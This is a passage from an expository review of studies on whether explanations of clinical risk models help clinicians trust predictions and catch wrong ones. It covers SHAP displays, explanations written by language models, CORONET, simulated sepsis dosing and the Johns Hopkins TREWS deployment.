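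The significance of this result depends on how hard the questions were. The easiest question about a SHAP chart is which measurement raised the score most, which only requires finding the longest bar. A clinician could answer it correctly and still believe that the measurement caused the illness. It is harder to say which patients the chart uses for comparison, or how far the score would fall if one value returned to normal. The 98% success rate suggests that the questions were fairly easy.

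Other clinicians have found these charts less obvious. Several of the heart specialists and nurses Haas and colleagues interviewed in Germany found the axis labels and units confusing until the interviewer explained them. One said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review of what hospital staff think of explanations, reports that staff were confused by decimals, negative values and outputs that don't sum to 100%, all of which can easily appear in a SHAP chart.

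The Sepsis ImmunoScore may also be easier to explain than most risk scores. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a random forest with at most 22 inputs, such as vital signs and blood tests. The developers left out treatments and subjective assessments, so the list of contributing factors can't contain items such as "antibiotics started". Clinicians order the score like a laboratory test and get a result whether the risk is high or low, so they can see the reasons for a reassuring result, which an alert would never show them.

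Watson and at least three co-authors of the SHAP study work for Prenosis, the Chicago company that makes the tool, according to the affiliations in the second paper. That paper cites the SHAP study as validation of the tool's interpretability. The company benefits from a favorable result, though this doesn't make the counts wrong. The second paper also acknowledges that only a prospective study can show whether the score improves care.

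### Three explanations of one deterioration score

In their study of 39 nurses and physicians, Brown and colleagues compared attributions, counterfactual explanations and if-then rules for the same predictions. For each of five patients, the clinicians learned that the model had predicted a high risk, looked at the patient's data and ranked the five features they thought best indicated this risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each.

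The first three rows of the table show average agreement with a statement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The last row shows how many of the five ranked features changed after each explanation.

| | Attributions | Counterfactual | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
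| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The average ratings for trust and understanding all lie between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Attributions scored highest in every row, but the differences are small. When the clinicians rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

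The advantage in the last row may come partly from the task. The clinicians had to rank features, and an attribution list gives each feature a number to rank by, while a counterfactual explanation or a rule lists features without their relative importance. The measure also counts any change in ranking as influence, whether or not the new ranking is better. On average, an explanation changed fewer than one of the five features, so most clinicians largely kept their original view of why the patient was at risk.

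The clinicians rated their own understanding, but the study didn't test it, for example by asking them to predict how the score would change with a new lactate result. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports don't always match objective measures. The clinicians also never estimated the risk themselves, so weight of advice can't be calculated. A change in the ranking shows only that they revised their reasons for a conclusion they had already been given, because all five patients were at high risk and the clinicians knew that the model had flagged them.

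Physicians considered explanations more important after the exercise than before it, while nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often and so have less use for explanations. Only 39 of the 62 people who started the survey, which took an average of 48 minutes, finished it. Those who gave up may have had less patience for explanations than those who stayed, which could have affected the results.

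### Explanations in prose

Language models can now write the kind of text clinicians seem to prefer. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 American clinicians, 25 of them nurses, to compare four explanations of a model that predicts death in hospital from an intensive care admission note. Two highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other using the model's attention weights, which help determine how much each word influences the model's calculation. The third showed the three most similar past patients whose outcome matched the prediction. For the fourth, the language model GPT-4 wrote the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

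Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best and 12 liked LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 complained that they marked irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". Eighteen agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME.

However, GPT-4 did not make the prediction or have access to the prediction model's calculation. It received the note and the predicted outcome and wrote reasons that would fit them. The attention highlights came from inside the prediction model. If that model did rely on words like "of", the strange highlights would be a useful warning, and three sensible medical reasons would hide the problem. The survey couldn't show how clinicians respond to a bad written explanation, because Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand for obviously incorrect or irrelevant information.

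Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, measured how closely a language model's explanations match a prediction model. They gave a small language model a patient's data from the first 24 hours in intensive care and the risk of death predicted by XGBoost, and asked it to explain the risk. They compared the factors in its explanation with the three features that had the largest SHAP values. In the 14 cases they could compare, the mean Jaccard index was 0.17, slightly below the 0.2 for two lists of three that share one factor. Half of the explanations had no factor in common with the top three.

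The researchers also tried a four-step version, in which the language model interpreted the data, consulted guidelines, considered possible causes and then wrote the explanation. The text referred to clinical guidelines much more often, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.14, and was slightly more plausible. But its overlap with the SHAP features fell to 0.08, which made it a worse description of the risk model. The sample was tiny. The language model had only 3 billion parameters, so a current one would probably write better text, but it still couldn't identify the features XGBoost had used unless someone supplied them.

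Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts deaths among intensive care patients with acute heart failure. It gives a language model the SHAP values, the patient's notes and a collection of medical knowledge. The model's text scored 0.807 on what the researchers call human-aligned metrics, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone.

Supplying the SHAP values makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. The prediction model in *NEURON* doesn't use the clinical notes, but the language model does. A sentence about a patient's worsening breathlessness might come from a note that had no effect on the score, and a doctor couldn't tell. A display could avoid this by putting the reasons for the score in one paragraph and other relevant findings in another. Software could also check that every factor in the first paragraph has a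 large attribution. Zhu, Xie and colleagues similarly recommend combining the text with an attribution check.

### AICare and the effect of a complete system

AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, combines several kinds of explanation: the change in a patient's predicted risk over successive visits, a searchable list of factors with their importance, a comparison with other patients, and a summary written by a language model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 16 participants, mostly physicians but also nurses and trainees. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year. The other three were obstetricians, who judged the risk of premature birth in pregnancies with more than one baby.

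Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence in their assessments with AICare, and both differences were statistically significant. Cases took about the same time on average, 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without.

The researchers compared accuracy for eight of the kidney clinicians, who were right in 29 of 40 assessments (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it. Confidence clearly rose, but accuracy may not have, since a difference of four assessments could easily be due to chance.

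The effect may have depended on experience. Five senior clinicians went from 14 correct assessments out of 25 to 20, while three junior ones went from 11 out of 15 to 9. In the 12 usable screen recordings, the nine senior clinicians took longer with AICare than without it, while the three juniors finished faster with it. The senior clinicians also inspected points on the risk curve and switched between views more often than the juniors. Zhu, Sui and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the model's reasoning while juniors used it to organize their own. That is plausible, but the senior clinicians could also have moved the cursor over the chart more because they were struggling to read it, and several participants called the chart messy or overwhelming. With only three juniors, even a large difference between the groups is weak evidence.

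Opinions of the written summary varied. One obstetrician compared it to a quick consultation note. Another found it poorly suited to her work and would have preferred the percentage risk of birth at specific points, such as 28 or 34 weeks. A senior kidney specialist called the text "boilerplate". Participants rated the summary's usefulness at 78 out of 100 on average, slightly below the factor list at 81 and the risk curve at 83.

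These results don't show what the explanations contributed, because the plain summary lacked the risk score as well as the explanations. Participants might have felt just as confident seeing AICare's prediction without any reasons. The blood-product study had a better design for this question because it included a condition that showed only the result.

### Preference, comprehension and uptake

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which clinicians tried predictions that came with explanations. Clinicians generally responded well to the explanations, but complained about the mental effort they required and about reasons that didn't fit medical knowledge.

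A favorable reception did not always mean more trust. In one study that the survey describes, clinicians trusted a model that predicts failures of blood clotting in the first minutes of hospital care. Adding an explanation did not change their trust, and they found the most detailed version too complex. In another, physicians judged the risk of complications after surgery more accurately when they saw a model's prediction with its top three factors. As with AICare, the prediction alone could account for the improvement.

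Gambetti and colleagues also describe a study of 24 intensive care clinicians who used a system that recommended sepsis treatments and explained its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, some weighed them, and some accepted only parts of them. An average weight of advice would hide these differences, so researchers should also report the distribution of individual values.

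These designs measure different things, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another. Hou and Wang's survey shows which explanation clinicians preferred, and their favorite was produced without access to the model's calculation. The ImmunoScore test shows that clinicians can read a SHAP display to some extent, but not that reading it changes what they do. The blood-product study comes closest to measuring behavior and provides reasonably good evidence that explanations increase uptake, at least for written cases in a single session.

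That effect could grow or fade as clinicians learn how often the predictions come true. A doctor who has seen twenty well-explained false alarms may give the next explanation little weight. Researchers would have to follow the same clinicians for months to find out, but few have studied clinicians' behavior at all. Of the 64 sepsis studies in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* that used an explanation method, only a few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or clinicians' actions.

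## Do clinicians use the listed factors to catch wrong predictions?

In the blood-product study, explanations made doctors more likely to follow advice, which helps patients only when the advice is right. To test whether a factor list helps clinicians catch mistakes, researchers have to show them both right and wrong predictions, some with the factors and some with the score alone. The list helps clinicians catch mistakes if they reject more of the wrong predictions when they see the factors, without rejecting more of the right ones.

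Suppose clinicians see 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With the score alone, they follow 60% of each kind. With a persuasive list of factors, they follow 90% of each kind. With a revealing list, they still follow 60% of the right predictions but only 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
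|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Persuasive list | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Revealing list | 48 | 16 | 64 |

With the persuasive list, clinicians make 74 correct decisions instead of 56, but they still can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, and they follow 18 wrong predictions instead of 12. The revealing list helps them tell the difference but leads to fewer correct decisions overall than the persuasive list. A researcher who reported only total accuracy would recommend the persuasive list.

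That list does well only because most of the predictions are right. On a ward where 10 of every 100 alerts concern patients who go on to deteriorate, clinicians who follow 60% of alerts, whether right or wrong, make 42 correct decisions (6 correct alerts followed and 36 false alerts dismissed). Clinicians who follow 90% make 18 (9 followed and 9 dismissed).

Comparing the two percentages can also mislead. Suppose clinicians follow 60% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, and an explanation then makes them readier to accept everything. They might follow 90% and 78%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, although they distinguish the two kinds as well as before. Psychologists correct for this with a measure from signal detection theory:

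$$d' = z(\text{share of right predictions followed}) - z(\text{share of wrong predictions followed})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In this example $d'$ is 0.51 both before and after the explanation. $d'$ is 0 for the score alone and the persuasive list in the table.

### Errors that a list can and cannot expose

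The result of such a test depends on which errors the researchers include. A false reading, like the breathing rate mistyped as 42, is the easiest to catch because it will probably be at the top of the list.

A list can also show that a high score depends on an abnormal value the clinician can already explain. A patient on dialysis may have very high creatinine every week because the kidneys no longer clear it. A model that has no data on the dialysis may treat the value as a sign of new organ failure. If the predicted risk is 22% and creatinine accounts for 12 percentage points of it, a nurse who knows the patient is on dialysis has good reason to discount much of the score.

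Missing information is much harder to notice. If the model has no feature for recent chemotherapy, chemotherapy can't appear on the list. A clinician might notice its absence, but a list of five factors doesn't show whether the model lacks the feature or the feature contributed too little to be listed.

A list of factors doesn't reveal poor calibration. If a model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients of whom only 15% have the event, the factors behind each prediction may still be real and medically relevant. The hospital can find this error only by comparing many predictions with the patients' outcomes. A list usually doesn't reveal treatment confounding either.

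Many false alerts don't involve an error by the model. If a model gives ten patients a 10% risk each and one deteriorates, its predictions were accurate, but nine of ten alerts would have been false. A factor list can't show which patient will deteriorate unless the clinician knows something about a patient that the model doesn't. It is unclear how many false alerts on a ward come from bad readings or known causes, so a list that exposed all of these might still leave most false alerts in place.

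### Two planted errors in a COVID-19 score

Few experiments have planted wrong predictions in a risk score based on patient records. In Bergomi and colleagues' COVID-19 study, half of the predictions were wrong and clinicians agreed with 86% overall, so they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. But there is no agreement figure for predictions shown without explanations.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, came closer to the test described above. They studied CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other staff assessed ten invented patients in an online questionnaire. For the first five, they saw only the recommendation and the score. For the last five,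 they also saw a bar chart of SHAP values and a plot of the patient among past patients, with colors showing each past patient's outcome.

In each set, the tool wrongly recommended discharge for one patient. Daniel, in the first set, had kidney trouble three days after chemotherapy, along with tumor lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. Christine, in the second set, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) followed the tool and discharged Daniel, and 11 (48%) discharged Christine. When the tool was right, participants made the correct decision nearly 90% of the time.

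The lower figure for Christine is weak evidence that explanations help. The two patients had different problems, and one may have been easier for doctors to recognize. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, and a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

The bar chart also couldn't have shown what was wrong, because both errors came from missing information. CORONET estimates how severe a patient's COVID-19 is and doesn't consider cancer emergencies. The plot of past patients may have been more useful. It showed that some people who died had scores below the admission threshold, which could have warned participants that a low score wasn't always safe.

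In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, participants' answers don't suggest that they had learned to recognize the tool's mistakes. When asked whether they understood why the tool made wrong recommendations, 13 of the 23 gave the same rating with and without explanations, and four gave a lower rating with explanations.

| Median time per patient | Decision agreed with the tool | Decision went against the tool |
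|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score with explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

The researchers suggest that explanations made people more confident in a view they already held, and made them think longer when they disagreed. Practice could explain the first effect, since the cases with explanations came second. It wouldn't explain the slower disagreements, but the increase from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant. Participants never gave an opinion before seeing the tool's advice, so the study can't separate those who already agreed with it from those who changed their minds.

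### Safe and unsafe doses for sepsis

Several experiments have replaced the risk score with advice about two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but doctors often disagree about the right dose.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw the patient's data alone, or with the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation and the features that had mattered most. The AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose with the data alone, and the recommendation with features shifted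 it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the features.

The features had no clear effect on the doses, unlike the SHAP values in the blood-product study. Doctors' ratings of the features' usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. The experiment didn't compare good and bad recommendations, so it can't show whether the features helped doctors reject bad ones.

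Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did make this comparison. In a simulated intensive care room with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse, 38 physicians each examined six patients, all played by a mannequin. For each patient, they prescribed both treatments, saw an AI recommendation with explanations, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two that were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

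The physicians could clearly tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where physicians only asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

It's less clear that the explanations helped the physicians catch the unsafe doses, because every recommendation came with explanations. The physicians also had other advantages, since the unsafe doses were extreme, they had just chosen their own doses for comparison, and nobody hurried them. Subtler errors might have been much harder to catch. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a skin problem in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

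Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reported where 19 of the same 38 physicians looked. The AI screen showed four explanations next to the recommendation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the advice. The equipment counted a fixation each time a physician's eyes rested on something. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of this difference came from fixations on the recommendation. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

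With so few physicians, the study could have missed a real increase. Looking time is also an imperfect measure of understanding, since a doctor can spot an odd item in a list at a glance. But the simplest interpretation is that the physicians noticed an alarming dose and rejected it because it was far from their own. Festor and colleagues also found that the physicians did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice, as they might have done to find out what had gone wrong. They did ask for senior help in 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice.

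The explanations also didn't prevent the nurse from persuading two junior physicians to accept unsafe recommendations they had rejected. The nurse tried up to three times to change each physician's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations they received.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Clinicians can accept part of an AI's treatment recommendation, which makes it harder to count their decisions as right or wrong. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the study of 24 intensive care clinicians that Gambetti and colleagues' survey mentions. The clinicians thought aloud as they treated four patients from an American database. They received no AI advice for the first patient, a plain recommendation for the second, a recommendation with the five largest SHAP values for the third, and a chart of alternative treatments for the fourth.

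Compared with the plain recommendation, the SHAP values raised the AI's average usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and its reported effect on clinicians' confidence by 1.08 points. They hardly changed decisions. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with any form of advice, and 33% of the time without seeing it. Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns in the recordings.

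| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the AI fully when unsure and overrode it when sure |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

A negotiating clinician might accept the recommended fluids but wait an hour or two before starting a vasopressor. Some clinicians who ignored the advice still felt less certain afterwards. The patterns didn't appear to be related to seniority, and both clinicians who always trusted the AI were senior physicians.

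One clinician did use the SHAP chart to reject a recommendation, asking why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of urea, would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group. The SHAP values showed only why the patient belonged to a particular group, so the clinician was mistaken to read them as reasons for the treatment.

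We can't tell whether rejecting that recommendation was a mistake, because the best treatment was unknown. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done. The study therefore shows how clinicians respond to advice they find questionable, but it can't measure whether they rely on the AI appropriately.

Eleven of the 24 said they would want to gather more information at the bedside. One physician said that if the AI's advice about fluids differed from their own view, they would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded and do an ultrasound scan. These tests would be a better check than any factor list because they add evidence that the model doesn't have. A list could still make the check quicker by showing which measurement to repeat.

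### When the list itself is wrong

Researchers can also test whether clinicians pay attention to an explanation by corrupting it while keeping the prediction the same. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a system that recommends insulin doses to hospital doctors in Shanghai. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and a list of contributing factors. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the improvement from adding the factors was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10.

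For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions so that the list made no medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians. The clinicians evidently paid attention to the lists. However, the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who noticed that the list was nonsense and sensibly became less confident could also have scored lower.

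Faulty lists can also arise by accident. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a 2026 paper, three physicians rated 50 cases with explanations from a model that predicts death among intensive care patients. The software multiplied each value by its weight without first subtracting the average, so the explanations listed sodium as raising the risk for almost every patient, whatever the level. For example, if the weight were 0.01 and the average sodium were 140, a normal sodium of 140 would contribute 1.4 instead of zero.

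A careful doctor could notice that a normal sodium level should not be at the top of the list. But the prediction could still be right even though the list is wrong, and a doctor who rejects a correct prediction because of the list makes a worse decision than they would have made without it.

### Why the factors catch so few errors

A plausible reason for these results is that explanations can confirm what clinicians already believe. If a doctor and a model both overlook the effects of chemotherapy, a list of reassuring COVID-19 findings gives the doctor more reason to make the same mistake. But prior beliefs can also protect patients. The physicians in the simulation probably rejected extreme doses because they had already chosen a dose themselves. Asking clinicians for a judgment before they see the score might catch more errors than an explanation would, though none of these experiments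 compared the two.

A wrong score can also have sensible factors behind it, as when a patient breathes fast because of pain. But this can't fully explain why clinicians miss wrong predictions, because they sometimes accept wrong advice even when the reasons given are strange. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed clinicians predictions from biased models with image-based explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians' accuracy did not recover even when the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 clinicians on written cases about choosing an antidepressant. According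 to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, explanations did not protect the clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

Strange factors are also an unreliable sign that a prediction is wrong. Some of the 86 doctors who chose sepsis doses complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't know. A doctor who rejected every prediction with an unfamiliar factor would reject these useful predictions along with the wrong ones.

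Lack of time doesn't explain the experiments well, though it probably matters on a ward. The eye-tracking group spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient but didn't clearly look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. In the computer experiment, doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without the features, so they may have barely used them. CORONET's results are harder to interpret, because nine of the 23 participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients.

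Despite these failures, a few results suggest that factors can help. The error rate was lower for Christine, and the junior clinicians chose more accurate insulin doses, although the dose recommendation may account for much of that improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested 121 participants outside a hospital setting. They identified about 60% of the people with strep throat when they had an AI's advice and some supporting information, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. But factor contributions helped only as much as examples or figures on the AI's performance did.

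In the most convincing example, from the CONCERN interviews, a physician discounted a misleading yellow circle because staff had documented a lot for unrelated reasons. Like the nurse with the dialysis patient, this physician knew why the data looked abnormal. None of the experiments with CORONET, the simulated intensive care room or the insulin system included this kind of error. They used missing information, extreme doses and shuffled explanations, so they provide little evidence on whether clinicians catch the errors that a list exposes best.

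A fairer test would use real ward alerts and add a false reading to some and an abnormality with a known cause to others. Clinicians would first give their own estimate of the risk, then half would see each alert with its factors and half without. Suppose the factors reduced acceptance of wrong alerts from 65% to 48%, the difference between Daniel and Christine. If each clinician judged one wrong alert, the trial would need about 130 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

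## How did clinicians use the factor display in the Johns Hopkins sepsis system?

The evidence on the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), comes from ordinary hospital work. Most experiments with wrong predictions instead used invented patients or old cases, and the participants knew they were in a study. Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged more than 30,000 patients at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C., and showed clinicians the measurements behind each alert. The developers recorded how clinicians responded, compared the responses with patients' outcomes, and interviewed some of the clinicians.

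### The TREWS page

When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list instead of a pop-up, and clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's record. Henry and colleagues describe three main parts of the page. The first is for a nurse's assessment, and the nurse can pass the alert on if the patient seems confused or shows signs of a new or worsening infection. In the second, a physician or another prescriber confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until there is more information. The third is for managing treatment. Everyone can see all three parts, but only prescribers can place orders.

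The page also listed the measurements, with stars next to the most important ones. The software chose which measurements to star by replacing each value with the population mean.

A star gives a doctor less information than a bar in a SHAP chart because it shows neither the size nor the direction of a feature's effect. For example, a 34-year-old patient might have a predicted risk of 40%, which would be 22% with an average lactate, 33% with an average breathing rate, and 49% with an average age. Henry and colleagues ranked features by the size of the change, apparently regardless of direction, so age (9 points) would get a star before breathing rate (7 points). A doctor who took every star as a warning sign would misread the one for age, because this patient's age lowers the risk.

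Two design choices make the alerts easier to judge. TREWS uses a patient's medication history but leaves out antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to start them can't be starred as a contributing factor. The version at the hospital where the interviews took place also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, a delay the developers added after feedback from clinicians. A doctor who opened an alert could then look for a problem that was already present, even without using the stars.

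### Interviews with 20 users

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. The clinicians worked in the emergency department, in intensive care or on general wards, and all had used TREWS for at least six months.

These clinicians had little time for the page's more advanced features, including the importance display, because of competing demands. They also didn't think that understanding the logic of a single alert would change their decisions. One physician was satisfied with knowing that TREWS was a machine learning tool that did "data mining".

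Some clinicians wrongly assumed that TREWS checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. TREWS actually combined many measurements and the patient's history into one risk score. The stars evidently hadn't corrected this belief, which isn't surprising, because a list of values with stars looks much like a list of crossed thresholds.

Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mostly from other sources, such as watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients and hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own. Clinicians also valued the training sessions, where they could question the design and ask for changes to the interface or the alert's sensitivity.

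Clinicians probably viewed TREWS more favorably because they compared it with the previous alert, which kept flagging patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician complained that the old alert prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart. Everyone interviewed preferred TREWS.

Clinicians also used TREWS for tasks that hardly require an explanation of the alert. They described it as a second pair of eyes, and it helped them decide whom to see next, remember urgent treatments and coordinate with colleagues. A nurse choosing which waiting patient to bring in first can use an alert without knowing which measurement contributed most to it.

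Physicians relied heavily on examining the patient to decide whether an alert was right. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one said. Henry and colleagues think that delaying alerts until there were symptoms to verify probably contributed to trust. The delay may also explain why the stars seemed dispensable. If a patient is confused and has low blood pressure, a doctor can take the alert seriously without knowing the model's reasons, but the doctor has much less to check if the patient looks well. Asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested, among other things, evidence from a clinical trial or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

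The Toronto clinicians answered differently: they imagined an unexpected cardiac arrest alarm and wanted to know which features had caused it. Explanations of single alerts may become less important after months of experience with a real system. But the Johns Hopkins study covers only clinicians at one hospital who agreed to an interview, and people who ignored TREWS may have been less likely to agree. The stars may also influence clinicians without their noticing, since a star could draw a doctor's attention to a lactate result even if the doctor never thinks of the stars as an explanation.

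### What clinicians did with the alerts

Over the two years, TREWS monitored 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. According to Henry and colleagues, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. For most systems, reported response rates are between 6% and 45%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

The 38% figure is based on what clinicians believed at the time. The developers later used the records to determine which patients had sepsis. Together, the two sets of figures show how clinicians responded to correct and incorrect alerts.

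| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 |
| Alerts evaluated | 7,603 | 20,640 |
| Alerts confirmed | 5,388 (71% of evaluated) | 5,256 (25% of evaluated) |

Clinicians confirmed correct alerts almost three times as often as incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity index (*d'*) of about 1.2. But about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not have sepsis by the developers' criteria. The system never issued an alert for 1,772 other patients who did have sepsis.

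The gap between 71% and 25% probably makes the clinicians look more discerning than they were. The developers' criteria for sepsis include orders that show a suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is likely to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the criteria. A doctor who dismisses the alert may not order them, so the same patient could count as not having had sepsis. On the other hand, some of the 5,256 confirmations may have been reasonable even though later tests ruled out sepsis.

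We can't tell from the figures whether the stars helped, because the developers did not compare alerts with and without them. Examining the patient could explain the whole gap.

### Dismissed alerts for patients with sepsis

The developers looked more closely at 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours. None had an antibiotic order before the alert, and all later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually lasting at least four days. Clinicians dismissed 712 (29%) of these alerts. The next table shows how much more or less likely dismissal was when each factor was present, after adjustment for the others.

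| Factor | Relative risk of dismissal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More severe acute illness than the median patient | 1.46 | 1.28–1.66 |
| Few typical signs of sepsis | 1.28 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 1.20 | 1.09–1.33 |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.19 | 1.07–1.36 |
| Patient over 70 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 0.66 | 0.56–0.73 |
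| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |

Patients had "few typical signs" if they had at most one of raised lactate, abnormal temperature and abnormal white cell count. The effect of this factor appeared only after the adjustment, so it is less certain than the effect of severity, which was clear both before and after. The developers suggest that very ill patients may have other conditions that mask sepsis.

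Clinicians who had recently used TREWS dismissed fewer true alerts. They may have learned when to trust it, or clinicians who already liked the system may have evaluated more of its alerts. Emergency staff saw more alerts than ward staff and usually know less about each patient, which could make them more willing to accept a warning.

A good explanation could be especially useful for patients without typical signs, since it might persuade a doctor to look again. But these patients' lists would contain fewer of the factors doctors associate with sepsis, and clinicians in interviews tended to trust explanations that matched their expectations. The TREWS data can't show whether this happened, because the developers analyzed the evaluations clinicians entered, not whether clinicians had looked at the stars.

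The developers also examined why clinicians dismissed true alerts, but not why they confirmed false ones. The confirmed false alerts matter most for judging whether a factor list helps clinicians reject wrong predictions. The developers acknowledge that clinicians could rely too much on the alerts and prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, and that they did not measure this.

### Earlier antibiotics and lower mortality

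Among 3,775 sepsis patients with no antibiotic order before the alert, the adjusted median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Some of this difference is almost automatic, because a doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will usually order antibiotics.

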